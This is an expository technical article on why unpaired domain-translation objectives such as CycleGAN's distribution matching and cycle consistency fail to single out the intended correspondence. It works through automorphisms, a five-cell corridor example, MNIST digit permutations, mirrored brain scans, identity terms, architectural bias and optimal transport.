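# Degenerate and Spurious Learned Correspondences Between Task Domains

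## What a learned correspondence is and what it is trained to satisfy

In machine learning, a correspondence is a learned function that maps each item in one domain to an item in another. The items may be images, words, measurements of cells, or the states and actions of a robot. A domain is a space of such items together with how often each one occurs and, if an agent acts in it, the available actions and their effects. People usually want a correspondence so that they can reuse in one domain what they already have in another, such as a policy that works in a simulator, labels for an image collection, or a reward written for one model of the world.

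Learning a correspondence from enough matching pairs is ordinary supervised learning, but pairs are often missing. Measuring a cell usually destroys it, so a biologist who has recorded a cell's gene activity cannot then take a different kind of measurement from the same cell. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its test cases. In robotics, the pairs may not exist. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can imitate a running adult but not at the adult's speed, so there is no moment-by-moment pairing between the two runs.

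The remaining case is unpaired data. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) popularized a version in which the learner gets a set of images from each domain and no information about which image goes with which. In practice, a requirement that the map preserve some structure common to both domains takes the place of the missing pairs. The intended map, the one that preserves the meaning the user cares about, normally meets this requirement, but other maps can meet it too.

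### Carrying a policy or a reward across

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task using states, actions, a transition rule T that gives the next state when an agent takes action a in state s, and a reward that scores the agent's behaviour. Kim and colleagues define a domain as an MDP without its reward, so a domain specifies the agent's body and the physics but not what the agent should do. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state.

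Transferring a policy between domains X and Y requires a state map g from X's states to Y's and an action map h from X's actions to Y's. If an agent acts in X and a good policy π exists for Y, the agent maps its current state s to Y with g, finds the action π assigns there, and maps that action back to X with h⁻¹. This gives the composite policy h⁻¹(π(g(s))). Kim and colleagues prove that if the maps preserve dynamics and optimal behaviour in a precise sense, the composite policy is optimal in X whenever π is optimal in Y, with no further training. The same maps transfer rewards, so a reward R on Y becomes R(g(s), h(a)) on X. An error in either map therefore directly affects the agent's actions.

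### Four things a map can be asked to preserve

Distribution matching requires the translated items to occur with the same frequencies as real items of the target domain. If p_X and p_Y are the source and target distributions, and g#p_X is the distribution of g(x) when x is drawn from p_X, the condition is g#p_X = p_Y. It is usually enforced by adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell real target items from translated ones by maximising the average of log D(y) plus the average of log(1 − D(g(x))), while g learns to minimise the same quantity. Zhu and colleagues noted a weakness of this condition, which is that a large enough network can send its inputs to "any random permutation of images in the target domain" and still match the distribution.

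Their remedy, cycle consistency, adds a return map f from Y to X and requires f(g(x)) ≈ x and g(f(y)) ≈ y, much as a sentence translated from English to French and back should come out unchanged. This prevents g from losing information, but it doesn't prevent g from scrambling the correspondence in a way that f can undo. In a simple case from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency* (2020), g sends each state of a robot to the state that its counterpart reaches one time step later, and f shifts it back, so the round trip recovers the original state exactly.

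Zhang and colleagues therefore use the dynamics as well. Dynamics consistency is the requirement that acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting:

g(T_X(x, a)) = T_Y(g(x), h(x, a)).

The action map here may depend on the state, since the same push can require different motor commands in different positions. Training minimises the average gap between the two sides.

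Distance matching drops the dynamics and compares geometry. It asks that d_X(x, x′) = d_Y(g(x), g(x′)) for every pair of items, so that things close together in one domain have counterparts close together in the other. A map that achieves this exactly is an isometry; rotations and reflections are the familiar examples. Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, measure the mismatch with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Its square is the smallest achievable value of

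Σ |d_X(x, x′) − d_Y(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where u(x, y) is the share of probability that the matching assigns to the pair x and y, and the sum runs over all x, x′, y and y′. The formula never compares an item of X with an item of Y directly, which is why it works for spaces of different dimension.

### Why a perfect score does not single out the intended map

An automorphism is a rearrangement of a domain that leaves the relevant structure unchanged. For a distribution, it is an invertible map m with m#p_X = p_X. If p_X is a bell curve with mean μ, the reflection m(x) = 2μ − x qualifies. For distances, it is an isometry of the domain onto itself. For dynamics, Mahajan and Tulabandhula (2017), in *Symmetry Learning for Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition, which in the present notation reads

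P(m(s′) | m(s), k(a)) = P(s′ | s, a),

where P is the probability of reaching the next state and k is a rearrangement of the actions that goes with m. Their example is a square grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west. Flipping the grid about its vertical axis preserves the dynamics only if east and west change places as well.

Let g be the intended map and m any automorphism of X. The composition g∘m, which rearranges X and then translates it, scores exactly as well as g under each objective. For distribution matching, m leaves p_X unchanged and g carries it to p_Y, so g∘m matches perfectly. If f is the return map for g, then m⁻¹∘f is a return map for g∘m, and the round trip still returns to its starting point. For dynamics, m preserves the transitions of X and g turns them into transitions of Y. The same reasoning applies to distances. The argument already assumes that both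 domains are known exactly, so neither more unpaired data nor longer training can distinguish g from g∘m.

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved this and its converse for Zhu's group's combination of distribution matching and cycle consistency. Given two perfect maps g and g′, exactly one automorphism turns the first into the second, namely g⁻¹∘g′. There are therefore as many perfect invertible maps as there are automorphisms. They note that the same reasoning applies beyond probability to isomorphisms in any category, that is, for any type of structure with its structure-preserving maps.

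The objective in such cases lacks identifiability. An objective identifies the intended map if every optimal solution equals that map, except perhaps on a set of items with probability zero. Among invertible maps, this happens exactly when the domain's only automorphism is the identity.

The same obstacle is well known in the neighbouring field of independent component analysis, which tries to recover hidden independent signals from an observed mixture. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) show that any valid solution stays valid after composition with an automorphism of the signals' distribution. They add that, for independent samples, no assumption about that distribution is enough to recover the true signals.

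These problems occur even with simple data. Shrestha and colleagues trained a small network on points in the plane for which they knew the true partners. The translated points covered the same region as the real ones, so distribution matching had worked, yet the average translation error was 0.83. Adding one known matching pair, called an anchor, reduced the error to 0.17.

### A corridor with five cells

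An agent can move left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It visits the cells equally often, and its goal is cell 1. A second model of the same corridor uses the names A to E for the cells and p and q for the moves. A is cell 1, B is cell 2 and so on, while p is left and q is right. The learner is not told this and must recover it from the structure of the two models.

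Every cell in both models has a visit frequency of 1/5, so every one-to-one assignment of numbers to letters matches the visit frequencies perfectly. There are 5! = 120 such assignments, and only one is right. Cycle consistency doesn't rule out any of the other 119, because every one-to-one assignment has an inverse.

Requiring the map to preserve dynamics constrains it much more. Only the two end cells have a move that leaves the agent in place, so a one-to-one map that preserves dynamics must send end cells to end cells, and this determines where the other cells go. That leaves two maps, the intended one and its mirror image. The mirror image sends 1 to E, 2 to D, 3 to C, 4 to B and 5 to A, and translates left as q and right as p. For example, moving left from cell 4 leads to cell 3, and the mirrored step, q from B, leads to C, the counterpart of 3.

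Comparing distances gives the same result. Cells 1 and 5 are four steps apart, and only A and E are that far apart in the second model. The Gromov-Wasserstein sum is zero for both the intended map and its mirror image. A map that only swaps the first two cells, sending 1 to B and 2 to A, gets six of the ten pairwise distances wrong by one step, which makes the sum 12/25, or 0.48.

Structure cuts the 120 candidates to two, the correct correspondence and its mirror image. The mirror image places the goal at E, the wrong end of the corridor. It translates the policy "always go left" into "always do q", so the agent walks to cell 5 and stays there. Neither objective has a term that distinguishes this result from the correct one.

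Small changes to the example show what the ambiguity depends on:

- If the goal were cell 3, the mirror image would be harmless, since it sends the middle to the middle.
- If the agent spent 40% of its time in cell 1 and 15% in each of the others, frequencies alone would leave 4! = 24 maps and dynamics alone would leave two, but only the intended map would satisfy both.
- If the learner knew that p means left, the mirror image would fail the dynamics test at the first step.

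The problem gets worse in higher dimensions because grids have more symmetries. Mahajan and Tulabandhula count d! × 2^d symmetries for a grid of dimension d, which gives two for the corridor, eight for a square grid and 48 for a cubic one. They use symmetries to speed up learning, which is safe because they also require the rearrangement to preserve the reward. In one of their grid tasks, an agent that treated symmetric situations alike needed about 37 episodes to find the optimal policy, compared with 136 for an agent that did not.

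A map that preserves everything except the reward can transfer the wrong behavior. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers an optimal policy only up to isometry, which was harmless in a mirrored maze but made a simulated walker run backwards on some training runs. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point with a three-by-three grid. The best route collects a treasure worth 0.5 on its way to an exit worth 1, and a second route of the same length misses the treasure. Matching the target domain's best route to either one gives a cycle-consistency loss of 0, but a loss that uses the target domain's rewards is 0 for the right match and 1 for the wrong one.

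### Permutation, collapse and failed training

A learned map can go wrong in three different ways, and people who work with these systems do not always keep them apart.

The corridor's mirror image is a permutation that gives every item a unique but wrong counterpart. A translator that turns a handwritten 4 into a well-formed 3 has the same fault.

A collapse maps many different inputs to one or a few outputs, and it can satisfy some objectives but not others. For example, a map can send every cell of the corridor to A and translate both moves as p. Since p leaves an agent at A where it is, acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. The dynamics loss is therefore exactly zero, even though the map is useless. (This is why the count of two above covered only one-to-one maps.) The same map fails the objectives based on frequencies, the round trip and distances.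 A similar collapse can occur when the forward model, the network that stands in for T_Y during training, learns at the same time as the state map, because the two can reach zero loss by sending everything to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the forward model first and then freeze it.

They also write that adversarial training may send all samples to a few targets and still minimise its objective. The corridor shows that this cannot be literally true when distributions are matched exactly, so the remark is probably best read as referring to discriminators too weak to detect the mismatch. A map can also merge states without being a collapse. Kim and colleagues allow a human's states to merge into those of a robot with fewer joints, provided the task needs only the joints that the robot has.

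The terms "spurious" and "degenerate" correspondence refer, respectively, to a permutation and a collapse that already have a perfect score on the training objective, so a better training procedure can't be relied on to fix them. Failed optimisation can also produce what looks like a collapse. Zhu and colleagues describe runs with the adversarial loss alone in which all input images map to the same output image and training stops making progress. In those runs the objective was never satisfied, so a better training procedure may well fix the problem.

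When Zhang and colleagues trained all their networks together, the maps learned to produce invalid states and actions for which the forward model's predictions happened to satisfy the loss. The computed loss was low, although the real dynamics would have given a different result.

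## Why matching distributions leaves many maps equally good

Zhu and colleagues' image translator, CycleGAN, trains on both distribution matching and cycle consistency. Its loss is simple enough that we can describe every perfect solution exactly. For images, there are usually infinitely many, and the intended map is only one of them.

### The loss, term by term

CycleGAN consists of two translators, g from X to Y and f from Y to X, each with its own discriminator. Moriakov and colleagues simplify the analysis by replacing the discriminators with a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. With Div for the divergence and E for an average, the loss is

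L(g, f) = Div(g#p_X, p_Y) + Div(f#p_Y, p_X) + λ · (E‖f(g(x)) − x‖ + E‖g(f(y)) − y‖).

The two divergences measure how well the distributions match in each direction, and the bracket is the cycle term. Zhu's group used absolute pixel differences for the distances in the cycle term and gave it a weight λ of 10. The divergences compare whole populations, and the cycle term compares each item with the result of mapping it to the other domain and back, so no part of the formula compares g(x) with x's true counterpart in Y.

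Zhu's group also used an optional fourth term, the identity term. Without it, CycleGAN often turned daytime scenes into sunsets when translating Monet's paintings into photographs, because a consistent change of tint can satisfy all the other terms. The identity term penalises each translator for changing real items from its own output domain, and adds E‖g(y) − y‖ + E‖f(x) − x‖ to the loss. Moriakov and colleagues analyse a variant, E‖g(x) − x‖ + E‖f(y) − y‖, which penalises a translation for differing from its input. The two versions agree when X and Y are the same domain, but not otherwise.

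Suppose two gauges measure the same quantity. Readings on the first are spread evenly between 0 and 1, readings on the second are spread evenly between 10 and 11, and the correct translation is g(x) = x + 10. The map 11 − x reverses the scale, but its outputs are also spread evenly between 10 and 11, and the return map 11 − y recovers every reading exactly. The distribution terms and the cycle term are therefore zero for both maps, so they cannot distinguish the correct map from the reversed one.

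### Why the perfect maps are a copy of the automorphisms

Composing a perfect map g with an automorphism m of X gives another perfect map, g∘m, since the return map m⁻¹∘f undoes it. Moriakov and colleagues show that g∘m differs from g unless m is the identity. If g(m(x)) equalled g(x) for nearly every x, applying f to both sides would give m(x) = x for those x.

They also prove the converse, that exactly one automorphism links any two perfect maps. Take two pairs with zero loss, (g, f) and (g′, f′), and let m = f∘g′, which translates an item with g′ and brings it back with f. This m is invertible, and it preserves p_X because g′ carries p_X to p_Y and f carries p_Y back to p_X. It links the two maps because g∘f is the identity, so g∘m = g∘f∘g′ = g′. It is also the only automorphism that does so, because if g∘n = g′ for some automorphism n, applying f to both sides gives n = f∘g′ = m. For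 the gauges, with f(y) = y − 10 and g′(x) = 11 − x, m(x) = 1 − x, which reflects the scale from 0 to 1.

So one can pick any perfect map as a reference and label every other one by the automorphism that leads to it. A different reference would change all the labels, and no perfect map stands out as the natural choice, the way the identity does among the automorphisms. Mathematicians call such a set a principal homogeneous space. It resembles a clock face without numerals, on which one can measure the angle between two positions but can't find twelve. Similarly, one can compare two perfect CycleGANs and learn exactly how they disagree, but not which of them, if either, is right.

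Rival maps remain even though real training runs never reach exactly zero loss. Moriakov and colleagues show that, without an identity term, the rearranged pair's loss is at most max(C, 1) times the original pair's loss, where C is the largest factor by which m⁻¹ stretches distances. A reflection or rotation preserves distances, so C is 1 and the rearranged pair's loss is no higher than the original's. Rearrangements that distort the domain heavily may increase the loss.

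The theorems assume that a perfect invertible map exists. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, concede that a one-to-one match between domains is sometimes a strong assumption, although CycleGAN and many of its successors rely on it.

### How common automorphisms are

This matters because automorphisms are common. Moriakov and colleagues show, under mild technical conditions, that a domain has an automorphism other than the identity whenever its distribution has a continuous part or two of its items are equally likely. If two items are equally likely, swapping them and leaving everything else unchanged is an automorphism. If the distribution has a continuous part, one can treat that part as an interval from 0 to c and reflect it by sending x to c − x. One can also swap any two non-overlapping pieces of the interval that have equal length, which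 already gives infinitely many automorphisms.

Matching distributions determines a single map only when the domains consist of discrete items whose probabilities all differ. Collections of images do not meet this condition, because object size and lighting vary continuously.

Swapping arbitrary pieces of an image distribution can be wildly discontinuous, and neural networks are ill suited to computing such functions, so a network might never learn most of these rearrangements. To address this, Moriakov and colleagues construct smooth automorphisms. They start from a Gaussian (a bell curve) in n dimensions that is equally wide in every direction, so any rotation about its centre leaves it unchanged. An invertible generative model, such as RealNVP or Glow, turns noise from such a Gaussian into images and can also recover the noise that would produce a given image. One can therefore recover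 an image's noise vector, rotate it and generate a new image from the result. If the model reproduces the image distribution, this procedure is a smooth automorphism of the images, and every rotation supplies one. The argument depends on how well the model reproduces that distribution, but Glow does well enough on natural images that Moriakov and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable.

Shrestha and Fu later proved, under weaker assumptions, that a continuous automorphism other than the identity exists whenever the density is continuous and positive and the domain is simply connected. Simply connected means roughly that the domain is in one piece and has no hole that a loop could catch on.

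Even a lopsided distribution with no visible symmetry can be mapped onto itself in more than one way. In one dimension, one such map reverses the percentiles, sending the item at the 10th to the 90th and the item at the 30th to the 70th. Applied to incomes, it swaps the richest person with the poorest and leaves the median earner in place, but the histogram stays the same. This works for any continuous distribution with positive density. For a symmetric bell curve, the map is reflection about the mean.

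An automorphism does damage when it changes the property the user cares about. A rotation of the noise by a tiny angle is also an automorphism, but it changes each image so slightly that a user might never notice.

### A network that permuted the digits

Moriakov and colleagues tested whether a network would learn a harmful automorphism by training CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, into itself. The obvious right answer was to leave every image unchanged. At each training step, they drew one random batch of images to serve as X and another to serve as Y. The translators compressed each image through a narrow layer and rebuilt it without skip connections, which would have carried details of the input directly to the output.

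They then labelled the outputs with a separately trained classifier and tabulated how often each input digit produced each output digit. The networks tended towards a fixed permutation of the classes with short cycles, in which, for example, 2s became 6s and 6s became 2s. The results matched neither the identity, which would have kept every digit in its class, nor a random assignment, which would have made the output class independent of the input class.

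Moriakov and colleagues' explanation starts from a code for digit images that stores the class in one part and the handwriting style in another. If such a code exists, permuting the classes while keeping the styles rearranges the images in a way that a network can learn. Ten classes have 10! = 3,628,800 permutations, and only one leaves every digit unchanged. A permutation is an exact automorphism only if the classes it moves are equally frequent and have the same mix of styles. MNIST's classes are nearly equally frequent, and a discriminator may easily miss the remaining differences.

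Zhu and colleagues had already seen a similar problem with street scenes. When CycleGAN translated photographs into maps that label each pixel by object type, it sometimes exchanged the labels for tree and building. It labelled 58% of pixels correctly, compared with 85% for a system trained on matching pairs. Not all of that gap comes from permuted labels, but they suspected that in some cases it might be "hard – or even impossible – to close" without some information about meaning. The theorems confirm this for any error that amounts to an automorphism.

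### Brain scans and their mirror images

Moriakov and colleagues' other experiment used BRATS2015, a collection of brain scans, and translated between T1 and FLAIR, two kinds of magnetic resonance (MR) image in which the same tissue looks different. They suspected that flipping a scan left to right would be close to an automorphism, since a large set of brains looks much the same in a mirror. After training, they flipped the outputs and measured the loss again. They also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares each output with the true scan:

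PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. The unit is the decibel, higher is better, and a drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. The training loss doesn't require the true scan, but PSNR does.

They trained four models with different weights on the identity term:

| Identity weight | Loss | Loss, flipped | PSNR, T1 to FLAIR | Same, flipped | PSNR, FLAIR to T1 | Same, flipped |
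|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 | 27.1 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 | 26.7 | 15.8 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 | 27.0 | 16.0 |

With no identity term, the flip raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the PSNR from T1 to FLAIR fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, which means the squared error grew roughly sevenfold. From FLAIR to T1, it grew more than elevenfold. An exact automorphism would not have raised the loss at all, so the small increase is probably because real heads and scans are not perfectly symmetric.

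Moriakov and colleagues flipped the output brain images themselves; the network did not learn to do this. Their translators in this experiment had skip connections, which make it easy to keep everything in its place. The table shows that the loss barely distinguishes the right answer from a bad one, but it does not show that training ends up at the bad one.

In other settings, training does arrive at a left-right flip. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) describes a method for matching the representations of separately trained models without pairs. In every failed attempt with images of faces, the learned maps sent faces to their mirror images. The top-ranked match was the mirror image for 87% to 99% of faces and the true partner for at most 11%. The method's objective differs from CycleGAN's and partly involves distances, but the wrong solution is the same.

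### What the identity term can and cannot do

In the lower rows of the table, with a weight of 10 or 20, flipping multiplies the loss by five, so the identity term clearly distinguishes a scan from its mirror image. Translation itself hardly improved, however. The PSNR from T1 to FLAIR rose from 23.8 to at most 24.6, and doubling or quadrupling the weight did not raise it further.

T1 and FLAIR scans are also a favourable case, because both show the same head in the same position. Moriakov and colleagues derive a bound that indicates what happens when the domains have less in common. With an identity term of weight α, and L_ext for the loss that includes it,

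L_ext(g∘m, m⁻¹∘f) ≤ max(C, 1) · L_ext(g, f) + 2α · E‖m(x) − x‖.

The new part comes from the triangle inequality. The distance from x to g(m(x)) is at most the distance from x to m(x) plus the distance from m(x) to g(m(x)). The latter has the same average as the distance from x to g(x), because m preserves the distribution. The rearrangement can therefore add at most E‖m(x) − x‖ to this half of the identity term, and the half that involves f works similarly. (As printed, the bound lacks a condition: this last step needs f(y) to have the distribution of X. Maps that match distributions, which are the ones at issue, meet it.)

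So the identity term can penalise a rearrangement only for the distance it moves items within X. If the domains look very different, the intended map already has a much larger identity loss, because every correct translation lies far from its input, and scrambling adds little by comparison. A user can't simply raise α to compensate, since a heavy identity term also penalises the translation the user wants. The scans fit the bound's dependence on α. For the three models with an identity term, the flip increased the loss by between 0.18 and 0.20 per unit of α.

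In the gauge example, the identity term can stop favouring the intended map altogether. Suppose the second gauge's scale runs from d to d + 1, so that the intended map is x + d and the backwards map is d + 1 − x. The version of the identity term that Moriakov and colleagues analyse gives the intended map a penalty of 2d. The backwards map's penalty is 1 + d² when d is at most 1, and 2d when d is larger. The intended map's advantage is therefore (1 − d)² while the scales overlap. It is 1 when they coincide, 0.25 when they are offset by half their length, and zero once they no longer overlap.

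Zhu's version does no better when the scales are separate, because it tests g only on readings that the first gauge never produces. This version can still influence training in practice, since a network that preserves the colours of real photographs is likely to do the same for a similar painting.

The identity term can even favor the wrong map. If both gauges have a scale from 0 to 1 but the second runs backwards, the correct translation is 1 − x. The identity term is 1 for this map and 0 for the map that leaves every reading unchanged.

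Shrestha and Fu ran CycleGAN with and without the identity term on image tasks whose target images they had rotated by 90 degrees, so a correct translation has to move nearly every pixel. They scored content with LPIPS, a perceptual distance between each output and its true counterpart, and realism with FID, which compares the translated images as a group with real target images. Lower is better for both. When CycleGAN translated sketches of shoes into rotated photographs of shoes, the identity term worsened LPIPS from 0.43 to 0.65 and FID from 55 to 131. When it translated MNIST into rotated MNIST, the identity term improved LPIPS from 0.34 to 0.27 but worsened FID from 16 to 34.

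### The same obstruction in 2025 and 2026

Image translators have changed a good deal since Moriakov and colleagues published their theorems in 2020. The theorems still apply because they concern what the map must achieve, not how a network achieves it.

*Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) starts from this problem, giving the example of a handwritten 7 that becomes a printed 3 even though the distributions match perfectly. The paper uses flow matching, a newer technique that learns a velocity at each point and moves source items gradually until they have the target distribution. This avoids the instability of training a translator against a discriminator, but the final map still only has to satisfy g#p_X = p_Y. In the paper's examples, CycleGAN and two forms of flow matching turned photographs of people into cartoons of different people.

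Shrestha and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the same obstruction and test it on rotated MNIST, where a correct translator only has to rotate each digit by 90 degrees. Existing methods produced clean rotated digits, but often the wrong ones. The translation error, measured as a root-mean-square difference per pixel, was 0.60 for CycleGAN, between 0.62 and 0.66 for four later or related methods, and 0.81 for CUT, a translator from 2020. Their own method, which uses one known pair, had an error of 0.20.

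Figures from Shrestha and Fu's 2024 paper show that poor distribution matching does not explain the incorrect correspondences. On the same task, CycleGAN without the identity term had an FID of 16.11, almost the same as the 16.07 of their own method, which uses the class labels. The two systems' outputs were about equally realistic, but CycleGAN's were three times as far from the true counterparts, with an LPIPS of 0.34 against 0.11. U-GAT-IT matched the distribution better than either, with an FID of 11.67, but still had an LPIPS of 0.25.

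The cycle term does not determine which image belongs to which, although Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* that it "resolves this ambiguity". They train CycleGAN to produce MR images from computed tomography (CT) scans, and propose replacing the absolute differences in the cycle term with a smooth approximation to the number of mismatched pixels. This raised the PSNR from 14.77 to 15.80 on nine test images, so it may well be a better way to train. But it doesn't change the set of perfect maps, because both penalties are zero for the same round trips.

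They also flip their training images left to right at random, a common way to augment a small dataset. If each image is flipped with probability one half, mirror reflection becomes an exact automorphism of both training distributions, and neither the distribution terms nor the cycle term can distinguish a correct translation from its mirror image. Moriakov and colleagues had left out such augmentation for this reason.

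Moriakov and colleagues advised against using CycleGAN for critical tasks such as medical imaging when the domains differ substantially. Yet CycleGAN often produces the translation its users want. Something other than the loss must prevent scrambling in those cases, and they suggested that the network's architecture plays a major part.

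## Why trained image translators often find the intended map anyway

Training often finds the intended map even though many others would score just as well, but not always. Lu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Guiding the One-to-One Mapping in CycleGAN via Optimal Transport* that in some settings CycleGAN learned a random one of the many feasible maps. A good explanation should therefore also predict when training fails to find the intended map.

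### The simplest map that matches

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, propose that the intended map is usually the simplest one that matches the target distribution well. They measure a map's complexity by the depth of the shallowest network that computes it. A map h has complexity n if n is the smallest number for which

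h = W_{n+1} ∘ σ ∘ W_n ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ W_1,

where each W is an invertible linear map and σ is the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant. A map that exchanges scattered pieces of a domain has a high complexity, because a network needs many layers to approximate its jumps.

Under this definition, the inverse of a leaky-ReLU network is exactly as complex as the network itself. So if two perfect maps g and g′ both have complexity n, the automorphism g⁻¹∘g′ that links them has complexity at most 2n. A domain with few simple automorphisms therefore has few simplest maps. Galanti and colleagues prove a version of this for approximate matches. Their proof assumes that a function essentially determines the layers of the smallest network that computes it, which they could prove only for networks with one hidden layer.

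They also predict that depth needs careful tuning. A network with too few layers can't produce convincing target images, while one with too many can also compute the rival maps, so nothing favours the intended one. To test this, they varied the number of layers in DiscoGAN, a translator similar to CycleGAN, and trained it to turn photographs of men into photographs of women. In the table, discrepancy measures how well a discriminator can tell the outputs from real photographs of women, so lower is better. Similarity compares each output with its input using a face-recognition network, and a higher score means the output keeps more of the person's face.

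| Layers | Discrepancy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| 14 | 0.086 | 0.100 |

The four-layer network keeps the face largely because it fails to make the change. Six layers give a reasonable compromise, and with eight or more the output is convincing but only weakly related to the input. The exact number of layers at which similarity drops is uncertain, since another table in the same paper gives a similarity of 0.280 for eight layers on this task. For eyeglass removal, the drop came between eight layers (0.347) and ten (0.114).

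Depth may not be the only thing that changed in these runs. In a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, extra layers often mean more compression, which would also destroy the details that make a face recognisable. A further experiment partly addresses this concern. Galanti and colleagues trained a six-layer network, then trained a ten-layer one with a penalty for differing from the six-layer network's outputs. The similarity was 0.204, against 0.106 for a ten-layer network trained in the usual way, and the discrepancy was only slightly worse (0.109 against 0.094). The deeper network could therefore compute a map that preserved more of the face, but ordinary training did not produce it.

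The cycle term was not always necessary either. With the adversarial loss alone, DiscoGAN produced related faces and turned shoe outlines into the right shoes, though it failed to turn handbags into matching shoes.

Finally, they looked for simple automorphisms directly. They trained DiscoGAN to translate a collection of images into itself and rewarded it for changing them. Shallow networks learned the identity despite the reward, and somewhat deeper ones changed only the background colour. Still deeper networks learned other maps, but translating the images back did not recover the originals. This supports the claim that simple automorphisms are rare for faces, shoes and handbags. Moriakov and colleagues later found digit permutations, which show that simple automorphisms are not rare in every dataset.

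### What the network's wiring makes cheap

Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the scale of a network's initial random weights can also determine whether training finds the right pairing. De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, trained CycleGAN on simple point clouds with known pairs and varied only this scale. CycleGAN recovered the pairs at a scale of 0.01 but not at a scale of 1.

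Their explanation concerns residual blocks, the main component of CycleGAN's translators. Each block adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output from scratch:

x_{n+1} = x_n + v_n(x_n).

If the initial weights are small, every correction v_n is close to zero, so the chain of blocks starts close to the identity. Training then tends to move items only as far as needed to satisfy the discriminator. Large initial weights scatter the items before training begins, and CycleGAN's main loss terms do not reward bringing them back to their original neighbours.

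Skip connections have a similar effect. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) adopts the U-Net design, in which these connections pass the output of each early layer directly to the corresponding late layer. This suits a task such as colouring a black-and-white photograph, where the edges should stay in the same places.

The convolutional filters in these networks are also local. Each filter computes its values from small neighbourhoods of the image and applies the same rule at every position. Giving a horse stripes requires mostly local changes, but moving the horse to the other side of the picture requires the network to carry information across the whole image. A left-right flip is harder still, because pixels near the edge have to move further than pixels near the middle. These networks can therefore keep an image's layout more easily than they can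 rearrange it. CycleGAN's discriminator adds another local constraint by judging small patches. Galanti and colleagues chose DiscoGAN for their depth experiments partly because such local constraints could hide the effect of extra layers.

This bias helps preserve the layout of an image but not necessarily its meaning. When Zhu and colleagues saw CycleGAN swap the labels for tree and building, every region stayed in place, so the network's architecture did little to prevent the mistake.

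The bias also hurts translation when the layout should change. In *TraVeLGAN*, Amodio and Krishnaswamy (2019) compared several cycle-trained translators with their own method, which has no cycle term. Plain cycle training did best at turning shoe sketches into photographs and back, a task that leaves shapes in place. For pairs of very different domains, they had to cut the weight of the cycle term to 0.1 before the cycle-trained networks changed the images at all. One such network, translating abacuses into crosswords, turned every black bead into a white square and every gap into a black one. The result was easy to invert but did not look like a real crossword.

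### Choosing the map that moves items least

If training favours maps that change their inputs little, one can write that preference into the objective. Optimal transport does this by choosing, among all maps that match the distributions, the one that moves items the least on average, usually measured as the expected squared distance E‖g(x) − x‖².

Choosing the least-cost map restores uniqueness. De Bézenac and colleagues rely on a known theorem that exactly one such map exists when both distributions have densities and the cost is a strictly convex function of the displacement, such as squared distance. Its inverse is the least-cost map in the other direction, so in theory the cycle term is unnecessary. The theorem does not guarantee that this map is the intended one.

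The two gauges from the previous section, with scales from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11, illustrate both possibilities. The map x + 10 moves every reading by 10, so its cost is 100. The backwards map 11 − x moves a reading by 11 − 2x, and the average of (11 − 2x)² is 100⅓. Least-cost selection picks x + 10, which is correct if both scales run the same way. (Squaring matters here, since the identity term uses unsquared distance and could not separate the two maps.)

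Now suppose the second gauge is upside down, so the correct translation is 11 − x. The distributions of readings and the costs are unchanged, so least-cost selection still picks x + 10, which is now wrong for every reading except 0.5.

A short calculation shows how general the problem is. If a map sends x to y and x′ to y′, exchanging the two destinations changes the total squared distance by

2 (x − x′) · (y − y′),

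where the dot is the inner product, which is negative when the two differences point in broadly opposite directions. A negative value means that the exchange saves distance, so a least-cost map never reverses the direction from one item to another. This rules out every reflection. For items spread over a region of the plane, the same argument with longer rings of items rules out every rotation too. In de Bézenac and colleagues' experiments, CycleGAN behaved as if it followed this rule. It paired points correctly when the target cloud was a shifted copy of the source, but not when the copy was also rotated.

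Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyclOT*, add the squared distance to a loss much like CycleGAN's:

L = mismatch + cycle error + α · A, with A = ½ E‖g(x) − x‖² + ½ E‖f(y) − y‖².

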